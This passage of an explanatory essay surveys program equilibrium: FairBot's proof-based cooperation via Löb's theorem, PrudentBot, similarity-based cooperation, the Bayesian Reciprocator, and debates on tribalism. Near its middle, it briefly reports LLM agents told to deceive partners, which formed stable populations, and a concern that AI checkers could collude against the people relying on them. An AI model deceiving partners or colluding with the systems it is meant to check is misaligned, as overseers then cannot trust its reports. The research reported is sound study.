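A program could instead run its partner's code to see what the partner will do. But if the partner does the same, each simulation starts another and neither program ever finishes. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes a solution in which programs occasionally act without simulating. Suppose a program cooperates outright 5 percent of the time and otherwise copies the move its simulated partner makes. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and all the others copy it. Against Always Defect,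 the program loses an average of 1 point every 20 games.

### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues studied another program, FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its partner will cooperate with it. It searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. Numbers can encode programs and proofs, so the axioms can also be used to prove what a program will do. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, no partner can exploit FairBot, because there is no proof that a defector will cooperate.

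It is less obvious what happens when two FairBots meet, since each seems to be waiting for the other. They do cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. The proof uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a system of axioms can prove "if statement *S* has a proof, then *S* is true". Löb's theorem says that the system can then prove *S* itself. The argument for FairBot goes as follows:

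1. Let *S* be the statement "both FairBots cooperate".
2. Suppose *S* has a proof. Each FairBot searches through all possible proofs, so it will find this one and cooperate. *S* is then true.
3. Step 2 relies only on how FairBot works, so Peano arithmetic can reproduce it. It can therefore prove "if *S* has a proof, then *S* is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove *S*.
5. Both FairBots find a proof and cooperate.

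Step 2 only asks what would follow if there were a proof. Löb's theorem then shows that there is one.

The argument leads to cooperation because FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its partner will cooperate. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) show in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that the same reasoning makes a program defect against its own copy if it cooperates unless it can prove that its partner will defect, even though this rule looks more generous. When this program meets a version of FairBot with limited proof length, FairBot defects and the program cooperates. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) settled this case in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*.

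The two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages and use somewhat different axioms, because the proof doesn't require their source code to be the same.

FairBot also cooperates with Always Cooperate, although it could earn 5 points by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault and propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its partner would defect against Always Defect. It uses a slightly stronger set of axioms for this second proof. The table shows what the row program earns in one round with the usual payoffs.

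| | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Always Cooperate | Always Defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **PrudentBot** | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| **Always Cooperate** | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Always Defect** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

CliqueBot, FairBot and PrudentBot each earn 1 point against defectors and 3 against their own kind. Each has an advantage over the defectors as soon as there are two of its kind, whereas a code made of moves has to make up for the point it loses to each defector. FairBot and PrudentBot can also help each other spread, but CliqueBot can't benefit from either of them.

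Unlike CliqueBot, FairBot is vulnerable to indirect invasion. In a population of FairBots, Always Cooperate also earns 3 points from everyone, so it can become common by neutral drift. Once it makes up more than half the population, Always Defect can invade. PrudentBot exploits unconditional cooperators, which stops Always Cooperate from drifting in directly. But FairBot can drift into a population of PrudentBots, and Always Cooperate can follow once FairBot has replaced nearly all of them. Reading source code therefore keeps out mimics but does not rule out indirect invasions.

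### How far the proofs reach

FairBot as described may search forever. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved that a version that only searches for proofs up to a certain length still cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough. If the limit is too low, it finds no proof and defects. Levine lists the required length as an open problem, so nobody knows whether the search would be practical.

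There is also no best program for every partner. Barasz and colleagues point out that a partner can reward or punish any feature of a program's code, for instance by cooperating with everyone except PrudentBot. They also stress that perfectly reliable exchange of source code is artificial, and they answer "no, not yet" when asking whether intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a single round.

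Duclaux and colleagues checked many of these results by computer and then simulated populations of eight programs, including Always Cooperate, Always Defect and the limited version of FairBot. Programs spread when they scored above average. All the simulated populations ended in full cooperation, usually with a mixture of FairBot and more trusting programs. This result assumes one answer to an unsolved question about proof length, which affects some pairings. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9 percent of populations reached full cooperation. The simulation had no mutation, so it could not show whether defectors would later invade the more trusting mixtures.

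The researchers also gave programs incomplete information about their partners. More information generally led to more cooperation, except in narrow ranges where programs knew very little. The researchers also proved a result for any signal that always lets each player switch to a program that behaves differently but looks the same to its partner. With such a signal, programs that always play the same way in the same situation have no equilibria beyond those of the ordinary game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. Mimics are one case of this problem, since a signal can protect cooperation only if partners can detect a change in behaviour.

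More cooperation isn't always desirable. Duclaux and colleagues worry that AI systems meant to check each other's work could collude against the people relying on them.

### Language models that read and write strategies

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well language models understand such programs. They showed 12 models the code of 239 strategies from the Axelrod library and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84 percent when they scrambled nearly all the names in the code. Predicting a partner's move is harder for FairBot, because that move may depend on FairBot's own code.

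In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play ten games of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each lasting ten rounds. Each program could read its partner's code during play. Between games, each agent saw the other's program and wrote a new one. The programs used their partner's code most in the first game. Later programs were simpler, often variants of Tit-for-Tat, and relied more on the partner's moves. Agents in a repeated game can respond to their partner's earlier moves, so this experiment doesn't show whether they would learn to cooperate by reading code in a single round.

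Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to cooperate without deception, some to deceive when it helped and some simply to maximise their score. They used the average scores to calculate which type would spread. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a coin-collecting game on a grid, the score-maximising agents took over. Access to a partner's code therefore did not reliably favour cooperative agents.

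### Cooperation based on similarity

Neural networks are poorly suited to reading each other in full, since at least one would have to take in a network as large as itself. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) let agents see only one number, a noisy measure of how much their policies (the rules by which they choose moves) differ.

In their simplest example, cooperating gives the partner 3 points and defecting gives the player 1 point, so each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Each player submits a threshold as its policy and cooperates if the measured difference between the two policies is no greater than that threshold. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player.

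If both thresholds are 1, the gap is zero and both policies always cooperate. The table shows what happens if one player lowers its threshold while the other's stays at 1.

| Player's threshold | Player cooperates | Partner cooperates | Player's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 3.00 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 2.90 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 75% | 2.75 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 2.50 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |

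A lower threshold lets the player defect more often, but it also makes the two policies less alike, so the partner defects more often too, and the player loses more than it gains. CliqueBot would stop cooperating if its partner differed at all, whereas these policies still cooperate most of the time when their thresholds differ by 0.1. But the only stable pairs that ever cooperate have exactly the same threshold, so responding to similarity lets policies tolerate small differences without giving them a reason to differ.

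Under the main theorem, players with a suitable measure of difference can reach, in equilibrium, any outcome that gives each of them at least as much as it could guarantee itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that includes mutual cooperation. The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the proof uses a measure designed to give 0 for the intended pair of policies and 1 if either player changes its policy. This measure works much like CliqueBot's comparison.

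A second theorem assumes natural conditions on the measure, for example that no policy looks more similar to a given policy than its own copy does. Under these conditions, the best equilibrium in certain symmetric games gives both players the same payoff, roughly because a player that earned less could do better by copying its partner's policy. The theorem also requires each player's move to add a fixed amount to both scores, whatever the other player does. The usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 don't meet this requirement, because defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector.

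### Can agents learn it?

To test whether neural networks could learn such policies, Oesterheld and colleagues built a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma in which agents could cooperate to varying degrees. Full cooperation earned each agent −1 and full defection −5. The two agents took turns adjusting their policies to score better against each other. All 26 runs that started from random policies ended close to mutual defection.

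The researchers then added a preparatory stage, in which they trained each agent to score well both with its own copy and with randomly generated policies. This taught it to cooperate with similar partners and defect against different ones. Right after this stage, the agents cooperated almost fully, but they partly unlearned this when they trained against each other. In the end, 26 of 28 runs reached partial cooperation, and the average score over all 28 was −2.77, a little over halfway from full defection to full cooperation.

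Like a recognition code, similarity-based cooperation is hard to start, because a policy that cooperates with similar partners earns nothing extra until its partner has such a policy too. The experiment overcame this by first training agents to cooperate with their own copies.

The rule resembles the one in the tag model of Riolo and colleagues, where agents helped others with similar tags. But a tag or green beard is separate from the behaviour it signals, so a mutant can keep the marker and stop helping. Here, the number measures how similar the policies themselves are, so a policy that starts to defect more will look less similar. This protection disappears if the measure doesn't capture the behaviour that matters, because a mimic could then change that behaviour without looking any different. The policies also don't need a common ancestor, since each player chooses whatever policy scores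 best.

### Inferring a partner's values

The Bayesian Reciprocator, an agent designed by Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, sees neither source code nor a measure of similarity. It watches what its partner does and infers what the partner values. With one partner, it chooses the action with the highest value of

*U* = *R* + *B* × *R*′

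where *R* is its own payoff, *R*′ is its partner's and *B* is the probability it assigns to the partner's having the same values. If *B* is 1, it values both payoffs equally. If *B* is 0, it considers only its own.

Suppose an agent can lose 1 point to give its partner 3. Giving is worthwhile when 3*B* is greater than 1, so *B* must be above one third. The agent starts with *B* at one half, so it gives to a stranger. It divides the remaining probability between a selfish type, which values only its own payoff, and an altruistic type, which always values everyone's payoffs equally.

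It then updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. Suppose 5 percent of actions go wrong and a new partner refuses to give. A selfish partner would probably refuse, but either of the other types would do so only by mistake, so *B* falls from 50 to about 9 percent and the agent stops giving. If the partner gives instead, *B* rises to about 66 percent.

If the agent had refused first, it could infer much less about its partner's values from the partner's refusal, because a partner with the same values might be retaliating. The agent therefore also has to estimate what its partner believes about it. Tit-for-Tat responds to the last move regardless of why the partner made it.

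Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the Bayesian Reciprocator in a Moran process. The payoffs and the number of options changed with every interaction, which would make it hard to use a fixed opening sequence as a code. Against selfish and altruistic agents, the Bayesian Reciprocator made up most of the population when partners interacted often enough and errors were not too common. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, it also outcompeted standard automata and maintained cooperation over a wider range of conditions, including noisy ones.

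The agent had a large advantage in these tests because its starting probabilities covered exactly the types of player in the competition. It never met a strategy it hadn't considered. A new kind of mimic that reciprocated until betrayal became profitable would be a harder test.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call their Bayesian Reciprocator a "parochial cooperator" because it cares only about agents that it believes share its values. Agents can share values without having the same code or a common ancestor, so this group can be much wider than a set of copies. But the Bayesian Reciprocator still values its partners for being like itself, whereas FairBot cooperates with any partner that provably cooperates.

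### Is tribalism a malfunction?

DeDeo used CliqueBot and FairBot to interpret his own simulation. In his Nautilus essay, he describes a spectrum of minds from simple machines, which he says naturally became tribal, to perfectly rational agents, which he expects to cooperate because they would all reason alike. He cites FairBot as evidence that different agents can cooperate if they are intelligent enough, and suggests treating tribalism as "a natural malfunction of any cognitive system".

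According to DeDeo's Nautilus follow-up, some readers drew the opposite conclusion, that "Tribalism works", since the machines had driven everyone else to extinction. DeDeo answered that the machines had also destroyed themselves, because their descendants stopped recognising one another and fought. He called this a generic feature of intolerant systems.

The critics are right that recognition codes can spread, but this doesn't mean that they benefit the population as a whole. In 100-round games, a population of machines with the six-move code scores almost three times as much as a population of defectors, but 2 percent less than a population of Tit-for-Tat players. These scores also leave out the strangers that the machines eliminated while spreading.

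DeDeo's reply also has a gap, because the eventual collapse doesn't show that intolerance was the problem. García and van Veelen found that every strategy in the repeated game can eventually be replaced, including tolerant ones such as Tit-for-Tat. To show that tribal cooperation is especially fragile, DeDeo would have to compare how long tribal and tolerant populations last, which neither article does.

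The other models suggest that tribalism isn't limited to simple minds. Tit-for-Tat needs only two states and cooperates with any partner that doesn't defect first, while a machine with a six-move code needs at least seven states. CliqueBot can read its partner's entire program and is less tolerant than either. The Bayesian Reciprocator makes elaborate inferences about other minds and is still parochial. Intelligence may let an agent look past superficial differences, but whether it does also depends on its goals and what it can observe.

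Philosophers also disagree about whether a rational player should cooperate with an exact replica, and Barasz and colleagues don't claim that rational agents in general would cooperate.

Some critics said that a simulation can reveal nothing about society. DeDeo replied that simulations are a disciplined way of asking "what if", and that this one shows how readily even simple evolving systems develop a way to tell themselves from others. That is a reasonable defence of a limited claim. The machines had no human biology or history, so a group can form around a code and exclude everyone else without either.

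This doesn't show that human tribalism began in the same way. People can learn an outsider's password, belong to several groups at once and remember how individuals have treated them. They also have laws and institutions that can punish someone for attacking a stranger. DeDeo's machines had none of this, and any of it could change which strategies succeed. Barasz and colleagues also caution that people's ability to read each other is only very slightly analogous to their own agents' set-up.

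Calling tribalism a malfunction also implies a standard for what a mind or society is supposed to do. The machines worked well by the standard of selection for as long as they dominated. DeDeo uses a different standard, citing the success of large, pluralistic societies, but that argument rests on human history and values, which he did not test in his simulation.
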